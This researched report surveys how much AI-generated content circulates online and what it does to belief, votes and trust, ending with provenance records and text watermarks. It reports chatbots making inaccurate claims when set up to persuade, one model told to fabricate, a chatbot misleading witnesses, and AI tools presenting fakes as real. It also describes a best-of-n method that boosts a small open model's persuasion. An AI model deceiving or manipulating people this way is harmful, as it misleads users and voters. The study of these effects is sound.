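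The figure for images is probably somewhat too high. On a test set with equal numbers of real and synthetic images, the detector's score was consistent with misclassifying 4 per cent of each kind. With those error rates, it would flag 12.3 per cent of images if 9 per cent were synthetic. The figure for text is even more sensitive to errors. If the detector wrongly flagged just 1 per cent of human-written posts, nearly three-quarters of the posts it flagged would be human-written.

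Chen and colleagues did not check whether the images were deceptive, and many political AI images are obvious jokes. They found that about 10 per cent of the people who shared AI images shared 80 per cent of them, so someone who followed none of that 10 per cent may have seen very few.

In a more recent audit, *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026 for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and examined a random sample of 400 of the resulting posts. They judged 43 (11 per cent) to be deepfakes. They used the definition in EU law, which is broader than the one used so far in this discussion. It covers realistic synthetic scenes of existing places and events as well as people, if a viewer could mistake them for real.

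Because of sampling error, the true share for these searches could be anywhere from about 8 to 14 per cent. This range does not apply to whole platforms, because the researchers deliberately chose subjects that attract fakes. But they counted a post only when they saw clear signs of manipulation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

The 59 deepfake posts with known view counts had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million. The less popular half therefore received at most about 1 per cent of all the views. Because people's exposure to deepfakes depends mostly on a few very widely viewed posts, the number of posts is a poor measure of it.

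Estimates for ordinary browsing vary even more. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a June 2025 audit in which AI Forensics found AI-generated content in roughly a quarter of the top search results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok. In *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, Kapwing says it opened a new TikTok account and classed 294 of the first 500 videos, or 59 per cent, as "AI slop". On YouTube Shorts the figure was 104 of 500, or 21 per cent.

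Kapwing sells video-editing tools and, as Search Engine Journal notes, has a commercial interest in the comparison between human and AI videos. Its definition of slop also includes low-quality compilations with AI-written scripts and voiceovers. More importantly, the algorithm knows nothing about the user of a new account, and real users' feeds change as they watch. People looking for something specific may find much less slop. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube's AI slop problem and how marketers can compete* mentions a study of more than 1,000 biomedical education videos in which researchers could identify 5.3 per cent as AI-generated.

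### The 2024 and 2026 elections

Kapoor and Narayanan analysed 78 election deepfakes from a database of cases that somebody had noticed and recorded. Such a database misses fakes that circulated only in a WhatsApp group, and it counts a picture seen by 50 people the same as one seen by 50 million. But if successful deepfakes had been very common, more of them would probably have been recorded.

*‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024), from the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, reached a similar conclusion about the US presidential race. It reported that the expected large volume of AI misinformation did not appear. Viral falsehoods about voting relied mostly on plain text, old footage and cheap fakes. A Russian network used an actor, rather than a deepfake, to spread a false story that Kamala Harris had injured someone in a hit-and-run crash. Most of the political deepfakes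 in a Purdue University database were satire.

Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during major elections that year. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that 12 per cent of election images on X were AI-generated, because fact-checkers have little reason to rate some AI-generated images, such as a picture of Trump riding a lion.

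Safeguards may have kept the 2024 numbers down. Meta and OpenAI both said their tools had rejected hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of the candidates, although some of those users probably went to a more permissive generator. OpenAI dropped its block on images of public figures in March 2025, so the 2024 numbers are weak evidence of what would happen without such a block.

Political campaigns were using AI-generated adverts by the 2026 midterms. Nieman Lab, a journalism site at Harvard, reported in November 2026 that political groups had spent $187 million promoting them, citing a count by the journalism institute Poynter. This was more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, so the 2024 total was no more than about $62,000. Republican-affiliated groups paid for about 90 per cent of the adverts.

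A campaign with millions of dollars can buy the distribution that Kapoor and Narayanan thought amateur forgers would struggle to get. Campaigns paid the $187 million to show people adverts made with AI, but many of those adverts weren't deceptive. Some used AI pictures in place of stock footage. Others were deepfakes, including one that showed a Senate candidate in Texas delivering an invented monologue.

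By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. According to Fortune, more than 70 per cent did not disclose the use of AI. Undisclosed use is not necessarily deceptive, since a viewer might not care that a generic street scene is synthetic. AI adverts had become common, but by late October the Ash Center had still found no standout case of deepfakes misleading voters.

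### Breaking news

Fakes could do more damage in the first hours after an event, when people want pictures and reporters have few. Maduro really had been captured when AI-made images of him in custody spread in January 2026, so the images misled people only about details, such as what he was wearing or who was holding him. Anyone counting synthetic images would still have recorded a surge of fakes.

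During the Iran war in March 2026, social media users claimed that an AI video proved Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu was dead. PolitiFact rated the claim "Pants on Fire", its worst rating. People seem to have formed this false belief because they decided a video was synthetic, so a count of successful deepfakes would not include it. The following week, PolitiFact rated as false a claim that another video showed Israelis fleeing to Cyprus. The deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found that summer also included fabricated war footage.

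Even people who use AI to check whether images are real may get the wrong answer. In November 2025, according to Full Fact, both Grok and Google Lens's AI summaries presented fake imagery as showing a real attack on a train at Huntingdon, in England. Grok had earlier misdated a police video of a London rally to 2020.

### How much of the web AI has written

Most estimates of AI-written text start from Common Crawl, an open archive of billions of web pages. Researchers sample pages and run software that looks for statistical patterns typical of text from language models.

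| Estimate | What it covers | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | English pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages published since ChatGPT's release | over a third |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age in all languages, August 2026 | about 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages of any age, August 2026 | 33% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |

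The claim that AI writes half of new articles comes from Graphite, a marketing agency. Its first study used one detector, which wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of human articles, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* averaged the results of three detectors over 55,400 articles. Each detector wrongly flagged less than 2 per cent of articles from before ChatGPT and missed, on average, less than 2 per cent of articles that Graphite had generated for the test.

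Correcting for error rates that low would hardly change Graphite's estimate. But Graphite tested the detectors on raw output from three models, not on AI drafts that a person had rewritten. It also counted only articles with a publication date and a technical tag that marks the page as an article. Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, found that only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date and that dated pages are not a random subset.

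Graphite's figure also counts articles produced rather than articles read. The agency reports that AI-written articles largely don't appear in Google or ChatGPT, and suspects they get less traffic. The AI-written share has stayed near 50 per cent since early 2025, perhaps because publishers learned that such articles do badly in search.

The other two estimates in the table are harder to reconcile. Pew's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI in 10 per cent of English pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) put the figure for English-only pages at 33 per cent a month later, though it used the same archive and relied mainly on the same detector.

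Part of the difference is that Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's errors. If a detector catches a share S of AI pages (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags a share F of human ones, the true share of AI pages is:

true share = (flagged share − F) ÷ (S − F)

The detector caught about 72 per cent of AI-generated English text in one large test, and Pew estimated that it wrongly flagged around 1 per cent of human-written text. Correcting for both errors would raise Pew's figure from 10 per cent to (10 − 1) ÷ (72 − 1), or nearly 13 per cent. Most of the gap between Pew's figure and that of Visokay and colleagues would remain. Visokay and colleagues' version of the detector wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of English pages from before 2022, which suggests that they set it to react to weaker signs of AI. They may therefore be counting many pages that a person wrote and a chatbot lightly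 edited.

The detector's error rates can be high for some kinds of page. It flagged 28.5 per cent of pages from before 2022 that mix English with another language, although almost none of them could have been AI-written. In other languages it identified only 36 per cent of AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimated separate error rates for different kinds of page, but the 24 per cent figure is still approximate.

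The rise in AI-written text is more certain than its current share. Pew analysed all its samples the same way and found that the share of .com pages with signs of AI rose from about 1 per cent in 2021 to more than 9 per cent in 2026. Visokay and colleagues found that the overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. These findings are consistent with Graphite's plateau, because if half of new articles are AI-written every year, the AI share of the whole web keeps rising as they accumulate.

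Readers probably meet less AI text than the totals suggest. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by how many other important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5 per cent of pages in the least connected group, which has sites such as a Louisville dog-walking service and a Swedish rabbit breeder. It appeared on 11.6 per cent of pages in the most connected group, which has sites such as the Internet Archive and the Financial Times, and on about 6 per cent of US government pages. They also cite an audit by Russell and colleagues of 186,000 articles from American newspapers in summer 2025. About 9 per cent of the articles showed signs of AI, mostly in small local papers.

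None of these studies checked whether the text was true. The dog-walking service may simply have asked a chatbot to describe its prices.

### Fake news sites and wrong answers

Some AI-written sites pretend to be newspapers. *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit*, an article on the British radio site Rayo, puts their number at 2,089 worldwide, with "little to no human oversight". The count probably comes from NewsGuard, which keeps a list of such sites. The article also quotes a report on the aftermath of the murder of three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024. The report concluded that AI-generated misinformation, funded by online advertising, had helped to spread divisive falsehoods. Without figures for the sites' readership, it is impossible to say whether they often have this effect or whether Southport was an exception.

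A chatbot's false answer reaches at least the person who asked the question, whereas an article on an obscure site may have no readers. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers.

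The most common problem was sourcing, such as a missing or incorrect attribution, which affected 31 per cent of the answers. Major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20 per cent. That is still a lot, but it is less than the 45 per cent that people sometimes report as false. The companies have since replaced those models.

Newer chatbots still have this problem. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked several of them about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation, sometimes even after Full Fact had published a correction. The charity chose difficult subjects, so its test does not show how often these errors occur in ordinary use.

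### Scientific papers

Researchers now produce so many papers that the outlets that publish them are struggling. On arXiv, a site where scientists share work before peer review, monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October, arXiv complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and limited each person to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October.

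A paper with little substance may still be accurate, and some of the growth may be good research that AI helped people finish sooner. The immediate effect is that moderators and readers have more to sort through. This problem is similar to that of checking fakes, even when nobody intends to deceive.

A researcher in Sweden invented an eye complaint called "bixonimania" and posted fake papers about it. Nature reported in 2026 that chatbots had gone on to describe it as real and that a published article had cited one of the fakes. The experiment shows that a false claim can spread from a bogus paper to a chatbot and into the literature. It can't show how many other false claims have spread this way, since researchers noticed this one only because they knew somebody had planted it.

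### What has risen and what nobody has measured

Production of synthetic content has clearly risen. Estimates for web text differ on the level but all show growth since 2022, and campaign spending on AI adverts rose from almost nothing to $187 million. More synthetic fakes also reach fact-checkers and Community Notes. Both groups have become more alert to AI, but that is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

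No one knows how much synthetic material a typical person sees in a day, or what share of it is false, let alone harmful. The closest estimates of exposure come from keyword searches and brand-new accounts, which don't reflect how people use their own phones. Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument that demand limits how much falsehood people consume therefore remains untested for AI video feeds, where it is weakest.

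A better study would recruit a representative group of people, record what appears on their screens with their permission, and check a random sample of it. Even then, the checkers would miss some fakes. Rijsbosch and colleagues' trained coders could not decide about 14 of the 500 posts they examined in full. Five posts carried the platform's own AI label even though the coders were unsure about them or saw no sign of manipulation. The study would probably undercount the most convincing fakes, which are the most relevant to Hinton's warning.

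## What synthetic content does to belief, votes and trust

Since nobody has recorded what ordinary people see on their screens, most research on the effects of synthetic content consists of experiments in which volunteers read, watch or chat with it and then answer questions. These experiments can show that the content changed people's answers, but they are weaker evidence of how it affects someone who scrolls past it at home.

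### Propaganda written by a language model

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, compared real propaganda articles with articles on the same topics written by GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. They asked Americans whether they agreed with each article's main claim. Of those who had read no article, 24.4 per cent agreed, compared with 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version and 47.4 per cent of those who read the original. When a person improved the prompts and picked out the best articles, GPT-3's propaganda was at least as persuasive as the originals.

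So even an old model could nearly match human propagandists, but the experiment gives little reason to think that machine-written propaganda is much more persuasive than human propaganda. Its main advantage was that it cost less. A Russian-backed website seems to have benefited in the same way when it adopted AI tools. According to Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, the site published much more after the change, and survey respondents found its new articles about the war in Ukraine as credible and persuasive as the old ones.

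### Chatbots that argue

A chatbot can also answer a reader's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot set up to change their minds, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

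The chatbots moved opinions by 9.4 points on average. The estimated effect was 15.9 points with the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people by about ten points and a 200-word message from it by about seven, so most of the effect did not require a conversation. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

Telling the chatbot about the participant added less than half a point, which supports the sceptics' view that tailoring messages to individuals achieves little. Packing the conversation with factual claims helped most, but it made the chatbot less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

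In the most persuasive conditions, chatbots made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate. Across all conditions, they averaged 5.6 claims, of which 16 per cent were inaccurate. This amounts to between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation in the most persuasive conditions, compared with about one in an average conversation.

The falsehoods don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. A model that the researchers had told to make things up was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use information. Perhaps the chatbots made false claims because they ran out of accurate ones. The result is mildly reassuring, but a campaign that only wants to win could still spread many false claims without intending to. The experiments measured opinions about policy, so they don't show how many of those claims participants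 believed.

Developers' safeguards may not prevent this kind of persuasion. The researchers paired a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a second model that chose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, matching an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone could use this method without a frontier developer's permission.

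### Pictures and memory

Edited pictures can change what people remember as well as what they think. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 Americans 24 photographs and then had them play Pac-Man for two minutes. Each group then saw either the same photographs again, a set in which AI had altered half of them, or short AI-generated videos based on one of those two sets. Finally, participants answered questions about the original photographs, such as whether soldiers had been present.

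| Second set | False memories of the 12 pictures chosen for editing |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 19% |
| AI videos of the originals | 24% |
| AI-edited photographs | 31% |
| AI videos of the edited photographs | 39% |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, but the edited photographs and the videos made from them clearly increased false memories. People who saw the videos of edited photographs were also more confident in their mistakes, averaging 5.4 on a seven-point scale against 4.5 in the control group. The researchers had labelled the second set as "AI-enhanced", but this did not prevent the errors.

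However, participants had looked at two dozen strangers' photographs for two minutes in total and were tested immediately afterwards, so some may have mixed up the two sets. A person who attended a protest has much more to remember it by than a single picture. The experiment also had no group that saw pictures edited by hand, so it can't show that AI edits distort memory more than older methods do.

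Those older methods worked too. Nautilus' *Fake images are getting harder and harder to detect* describes a 2007 experiment with doctored photographs of two real protests. People who saw them remembered the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square as larger, and a 2003 protest in Rome as more violent, than people who saw the originals did. Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories* reports that in 2023, researchers in Ireland showed nearly 440 people deepfaked clips of film remakes that did not exist. About half of the participants formed false memories of the films. Written descriptions of the remakes worked just as well, according to TweakTown's *Scientists prove they can implant false memories into people with AI-generated deepfakes*.

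A chatbot can distort people's memories without using images. MIT Media Lab describes a study in which a chatbot questioned witnesses and misled them in 36.4 per cent of their responses.

Studies of fake news also differ on how much pictures matter. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports an experiment in which deepfake videos fooled people no more often than false stories in other formats. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, found that people were more likely to believe false headlines when the accompanying AI image looked realistic and seemed to prove the story. Both results may be right, because a video may be no more convincing than a well-written false story, while a convincing photograph can still make a headline more believable when it offers no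 other evidence.

A deepfake can also do harm without deceiving anyone. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments in which people thought worse of politicians after watching deepfakes of them, even when they realised the videos were fake. Fact-checks made people less likely to believe the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations, so studies that measure only belief will miss this harm. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week.

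### Why the effects may shrink outside the laboratory

Hackenburg and colleagues say that perhaps the most important limit on their results is that paid participants read what researchers give them, while most people at home can stop reading.

Suppose that one voter in 50 has such a conversation a month before an election, that it moves her by the average 9.4 points, and that 40 per cent of the effect lasts until polling day. She ends up 3.8 points closer to the chatbot's side, but the average across all voters moves by less than a tenth of a point. A chatbot for the other party could offset some of that shift. The effect would be larger if people met persuasive chatbots without looking for them, such as in a search engine or a companion app they already use.

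People also argue with what they see, but few experiments let them. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed comments on a tweet that used an AI-generated recording to attack a Sudanese general. Only 10.3 per cent of the comments mentioned AI, while 37 per cent expressed distrust of the source and another 15.1 per cent supported the general. Most commenters rejected the tweet, but mainly because it clashed with their politics. This fits the sceptics' argument that people judge a fake by who shares it. But people who reject a fake for political reasons will probably reject genuine recordings for those reasons too.

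### Votes

A change in opinion matters more if it changes a vote, but changes in votes are much harder to measure. Reviews of the 2024 and 2026 elections looked for prominent deepfakes that had misled voters and found few or none. This is good evidence against a very large effect, because a fake that moved a national result by ten points would probably have left a visible gap between the final polls and the vote count.

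Experiments could easily miss smaller effects, yet some elections are decided by less than a percentage point. In a close race, an experiment would need about 39,000 voters in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point change in a candidate's share of the vote. To detect a change of a tenth of a point, it would need nearly four million in each.

A real election doesn't provide comparable groups of voters who did and didn't see a fake. Those who saw it may have been more partisan to begin with, so they might have voted differently anyway. Researchers can ask voters which fakes they saw, but many people can't recognise a fake, and the voters it deceived are the least likely to report it. Such surveys would therefore tend to understate a fake's influence.

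Two days before Slovakia's September 2023 election, a fake audio recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party came second, about five points behind the winner. Nobody knows how it would have done without the recording, and voters had many other reasons to choose the winner, though some commentators concluded that the recording had decided the election.

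The timing of a fake may matter more than its quality. If the damage to a politician's reputation mostly fades within a week, as in the experiments PsyPost described, a deepfake released in spring will probably have little effect on an autumn election. One released on the eve of the vote could influence voters before the effect fades or anyone publishes a correction.

### Denying a genuine scandal

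The second harm is disbelief in things that are true. In 2021 and 2022, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natalia Bueno ran the first experiments on the liar's dividend, five in all, with more than 15,000 Americans in total. Participants read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which a former politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a denial, invented by the researchers, that dismissed the story as misinformation. One version of the denial stressed how hard it had become to know what was true, and the other blamed political opponents.

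Both denials worked against written reports. In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of the people who read no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read a denial. The politician also gained support from members of the other party, though when he blamed opponents, he gained less from them than from his own party. This counts against the suggestion by Simon, Altay and Mercier that such denials work mainly on people who already support the liar.

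The denials mostly failed against video. Two experiments tested both versions, and the only gain in the four comparisons came from the denial that blamed opponents, in the November 2022 experiment. So recordings at that time still worked much like Rini's "epistemic backstop" against lies.

Video generators have improved a lot since then. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, report a newer test from early 2024 with 182 participants in Germany, most of them students. Each participant watched a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring their words in a speech, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

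Participants who read the deepfake claim rated the politicians' leadership at 4.4 and 4.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for both after an apology. They were also more likely to think someone had manipulated the video. Grohmann and colleagues conclude that a liar's dividend exists for video after all.

Their comparison may overstate the dividend. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk, which is a good reason to think less of his leadership, whereas the earlier video experiments compared a denial with silence. The researchers' analysis attributes only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings to participants' doubts about the video. Most of the rest could have arisen because the apology lowered his ratings.

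The result for the group that read an apology is more worrying. Asked whether one of the videos was manipulated, they gave an average answer of 4.1, where 4 meant undecided. They weren't sure the video was genuine even though they had just read the politician's admission. The video's subject may partly explain their doubt, since slowing down a normal speech also makes a person sound drunk.

It is also unclear how much AI contributes to the liar's dividend. Schiff and colleagues found that a claim of misinformation worked slightly better than a plain denial, but the difference could have been due to chance. Guilty politicians were denying accusations long before deepfakes existed. In one of the experiments, the politician's small gain disappeared when participants also read a fact-check rejecting the denial.

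### Real cases

Public figures have responded to unwelcome recordings and images by suggesting that they may be fake. In a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that recorded remarks by Elon Musk about the company's driver-assistance system were genuine, arguing that he was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge rejected the argument. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit was an AI fake, although reporters and thousands of others had been there. In September 2025, he said that a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window was probably AI, although his press office had already treated it as real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

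Innocent people can also struggle to prove that a video is real. *«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI"), a Greek article by Βλαχάκης (2026), covers genuine videos that people have dismissed as AI, including cases involving Benjamin Netanyahu and Tesla. During the Iran war in March 2026, The New York Times reported that Netanyahu had posted a "proof of life" video while AI was making people doubt what was real, according to the encyclopedia entry *Liar's dividend*. He was telling the truth, but a video was no longer enough to prove it.

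Other cases are harder to classify. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of spreading AI-generated images of the unrest. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that he did not say which images he meant. Some may well have been fake, but nobody can check such a vague accusation, and it can cast doubt on genuine footage of the same riots.

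These cases show that powerful people see an advantage in blaming AI, but not that it works. Witnesses and footage from other cameras contradicted Trump's claim about the Detroit crowd, and no study has measured how many people believed him. A denial is probably most useful when there is only one recording and no independent witness.

### Warnings and general distrust

The third harm is that people give up on finding out what is true. Researchers have studied a milder version, in which warnings about fakes make people doubt real news, as Tulin and colleagues found in Canada. Two older studies cited in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reported similar effects. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found in 2022 that warning Americans about deepfakes did not help them spot manipulated political videos but made them more likely to call real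 ones fake. In 2020, Vaccari and Chadwick found that a deepfake of Barack Obama left British viewers uncertain more often than it deceived them, and that uncertain viewers trusted news on social media less.

PsyPost reports, however, that media literacy warnings had almost no measurable effect of any kind in the experiments on deepfakes and political reputations. Whether a warning backfires may depend on whether it only tells people that fakes exist or also teaches them how to confirm that something is real.

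Constant scepticism also takes effort. Cuihua Shen of the University of California, Davis, compares this burden on users to the harm from pollution, but nobody has yet measured it. *Who Bears the Costs of Fake AI Images and Misinformation Online?* (Russell, 2026) describes two of her recent studies. One catalogues the oddities in 28,000 AI-generated Instagram images, and the other compares ways of measuring media literacy. Neither records how much time people spend doubting pictures, or what they stop reading as a result.

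Surveys provide the only direct evidence of withdrawal. In a YouGov poll of British adults for Full Fact (2026), 80 per cent said they were concerned about political misinformation. Of those, 48 per cent said it had harmed their trust in political institutions over the past year, 42 per cent said it had harmed their confidence that elections are free and fair, and 27 per cent (about 22 per cent of all adults) said it had made them less likely to vote.

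If a fifth of a country really had become less likely to vote, the harm would be very serious. But people are poor judges of why their own behaviour changes, and someone who already disliked politicians may blame misinformation because it sounds more respectable. The question also covered all political misinformation, including misleading claims by politicians, and did not separate out AI.

### Whether AI explains falling trust

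Trust in the news is low in many countries, but much of the decline happened before AI could generate convincing video. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media was 72 per cent in 1976, 32 per cent in 2016 and 28 per cent in 2025. Nine-tenths of that fall had happened by 2016, and political polarisation, cable television and the internet are more plausible causes of it than AI.

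In many other countries, trust in news did not fall in the years when image and video generators spread. The annual *Digital News Report*, which surveys dozens of countries, put overall trust at 44 per cent in 2021, during the pandemic, and at 40 per cent in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

AI could have affected trust even if the average stayed flat. It could have lowered trust while something else raised it, or lowered trust in pictures from strangers while sending people back to newspapers they know. Ferrara predicted this kind of shift towards authenticated channels. General questions about "the news" can't detect it, so surveys would need separate questions about videos, strangers' posts and familiar outlets.

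The experiments on the liar's dividend don't show a loss of general trust either. In both Schiff and colleagues' experiments and the German one, reading a false claim of misinformation did not directly lower trust in the media, except when compared with reading an apology, and the apology may have raised trust by confirming the story. Grohmann and colleagues did find that participants who doubted the genuine video trusted the media less, but the link was weak, and distrust of the media could equally have caused the doubt. All these participants read only one denial, and hundreds of denials over several years might have a different effect.

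### People who verify for a living

In 2026, CJR's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes* interviewed journalists and researchers who reconstruct events from videos, satellite pictures and social media posts, and who see far more doubtful footage than most people. Imogen Piper, who does this work at the Washington Post, was less worried about exposing fakes than about "how we prove to people that something is real".

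An investigator may need to find only one impossible shadow to expose a fake, but to show that a video is genuine she has to establish where, when and by whom it was filmed, then persuade an audience that may distrust her as well as the video. Hadi Al Khatib, who founded the Syrian Archive, a collection of war footage, told the Columbia Journalism Review that his team now disbelieves what it finds online until other sources confirm it, which it did not have to do when it began in 2011.

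Henk van Ess, who trains investigators, considers partly real pictures the hardest to catch. Someone can change only the badge on a soldier's uniform in a genuine photograph of an atrocity, so that the picture incriminates the wrong army. Nearly everything an investigator checks, such as the buildings and the weather, will then be correct. Van Ess told Poynter (2026) in February that 60 to 70 per cent of this work is human rather than technical, so better detection software can take over only part of it.

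AI is only one of the problems investigators face. Alison Killing of the Financial Times said that much less footage had come out of Gaza and Iran than out of Syria and Ukraine, partly because people who commit abuses have learned how dangerous video can be to them. This shortage matters because a second independent clip is the best answer to a suspicion of fakery. The satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily pictures of the Middle East in April 2026. Manisha Ganguly of the Guardian said the work now requires expensive software, where a laptop and a phone used to be enough. The BBC has closed its social media investigations unit, according to *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

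Investigators can also disagree about genuine footage. After an explosion at the Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza in October 2023, several newsrooms analysed videos of the blast and reached conflicting conclusions about who was responsible. Some had to correct their work. People who followed the coverage had a reason, unrelated to AI, to trust such investigations less.

Interviewees with no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem agree that they must now do more to establish that real footage is real. Malachy Browne, who leads visual investigations at The New York Times, expects visual and audio verification to become "extremely challenging", according to Reuters Institute's *New York Times’ Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*. The interviews are a small selection of opinions, and none gives figures for hours or costs.

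### Which harm has the best evidence

The strongest evidence is that synthetic content can create false beliefs. Large randomised experiments have found that AI-written arguments change opinions, and smaller ones have found that edited pictures change memories. It is still unclear how often this happens outside experiments, whether it changes votes, and how much more harmful AI is than a human propagandist or a skilled photo editor.

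The second effect is that people disbelieve true things. Denying written reports clearly helped politicians, and in several experiments warnings about fakes made people reject genuine items. The results conflict for video, where AI should matter most. The only video test since 2022 was small and compared a denial with a confession.

Of the three harms, withdrawal has by far the weakest evidence, little of it beyond people's own accounts of why they trust or vote less. It is also the hardest to study. A researcher can test for a false belief in a ten-minute survey, but people who have stopped following the news are less likely to answer a survey about it. Withdrawal could therefore be the most common of the three harms despite the weak evidence.

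## Whether labels, provenance records and disclosure laws can help

Provenance records are meant to make it easier for investigators to prove that footage is real, by including reliable evidence of its origin in the file. Watermarks help people identify AI output. Laws in the EU, China and California now require companies to mark synthetic media.

### How a provenance record works

The main standard for provenance records comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Meta. A record goes through five steps:

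1. A camera, editing program or AI generator produces a file and runs it through a formula to get a short code called a hash. Even a tiny change to the picture would produce a different hash.
2. The software writes a record that contains the hash and statements about the file, such as when the camera took the picture, what edits someone made and whether AI was involved.
3. The software signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it.
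4. The record usually travels inside the file.
5. A viewer's app recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the record, and checks the signature and whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

Henk van Ess worried about forgers who change only the badge on a soldier's uniform. That edit would change the picture's hash, so the app would show that the picture no longer matched the photographer's record. The same mismatch would occur if an honest newspaper cropped the picture with an older program, so a failed check does not prove deception.

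A valid provenance record shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. C2PA stresses that the record cannot show whether the content is true. But a record could expose some fakes made without AI, which are more common than AI-generated ones. If a photograph from an old war circulates as today's news, a record with the original date would contradict the caption.

Adam Rose of the Starling Lab, which studies ways to authenticate digital evidence, argued in Poynter (2026) that companies should label what is real instead of AI-generated content. He described how, after federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, people dismissed a genuine video of him as AI-generated. Sony and Leica offer provenance records on a limited number of cameras, but many apps and social networks cannot display these records.

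Rose expects that once provenance records are normal, people will be sceptical of anything without one. C2PA says it does not intend to create such a two-tier system. If Rose is right, records will help photographers with new cameras, but they will also make it easier for a guilty politician to dismiss a genuine video that a witness filmed on an old phone.

### A watermark made of word choices

A text watermark is a pattern in the words a model chooses. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes one method. Just before the model picks each token, the software uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into two halves, green and red, and slightly raises the scores of the green tokens so that the model picks them more often. The division changes from token to token, and readers don't notice the pattern. Anyone who knows the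 rule can recreate the halves from the text and count the green tokens.

A person who writes without knowing the lists will use green tokens about half the time. In a text of 200 tokens, that is 100 on average. If a detector counts 130, it calculates:

z = (green tokens − T/2) ÷ √(T/4) = (130 − 100) ÷ √50 ≈ 4.2

Here T is the number of tokens, and z is how far the count is above average, in standard deviations (the usual size of its random variation). Chance produces a z above 4 only about three times in 100,000.

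In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test, watermarked texts of 200 tokens contained an average of 159.5 "green" tokens, the ones the watermark makes more likely, and the detector caught 98.4 per cent of the texts at a z-score threshold of 4. The watermark can also survive some editing. If an editor changed 200 tokens in a text of 1,000 green tokens in the most damaging way possible, the z-score would still be about 6.3.

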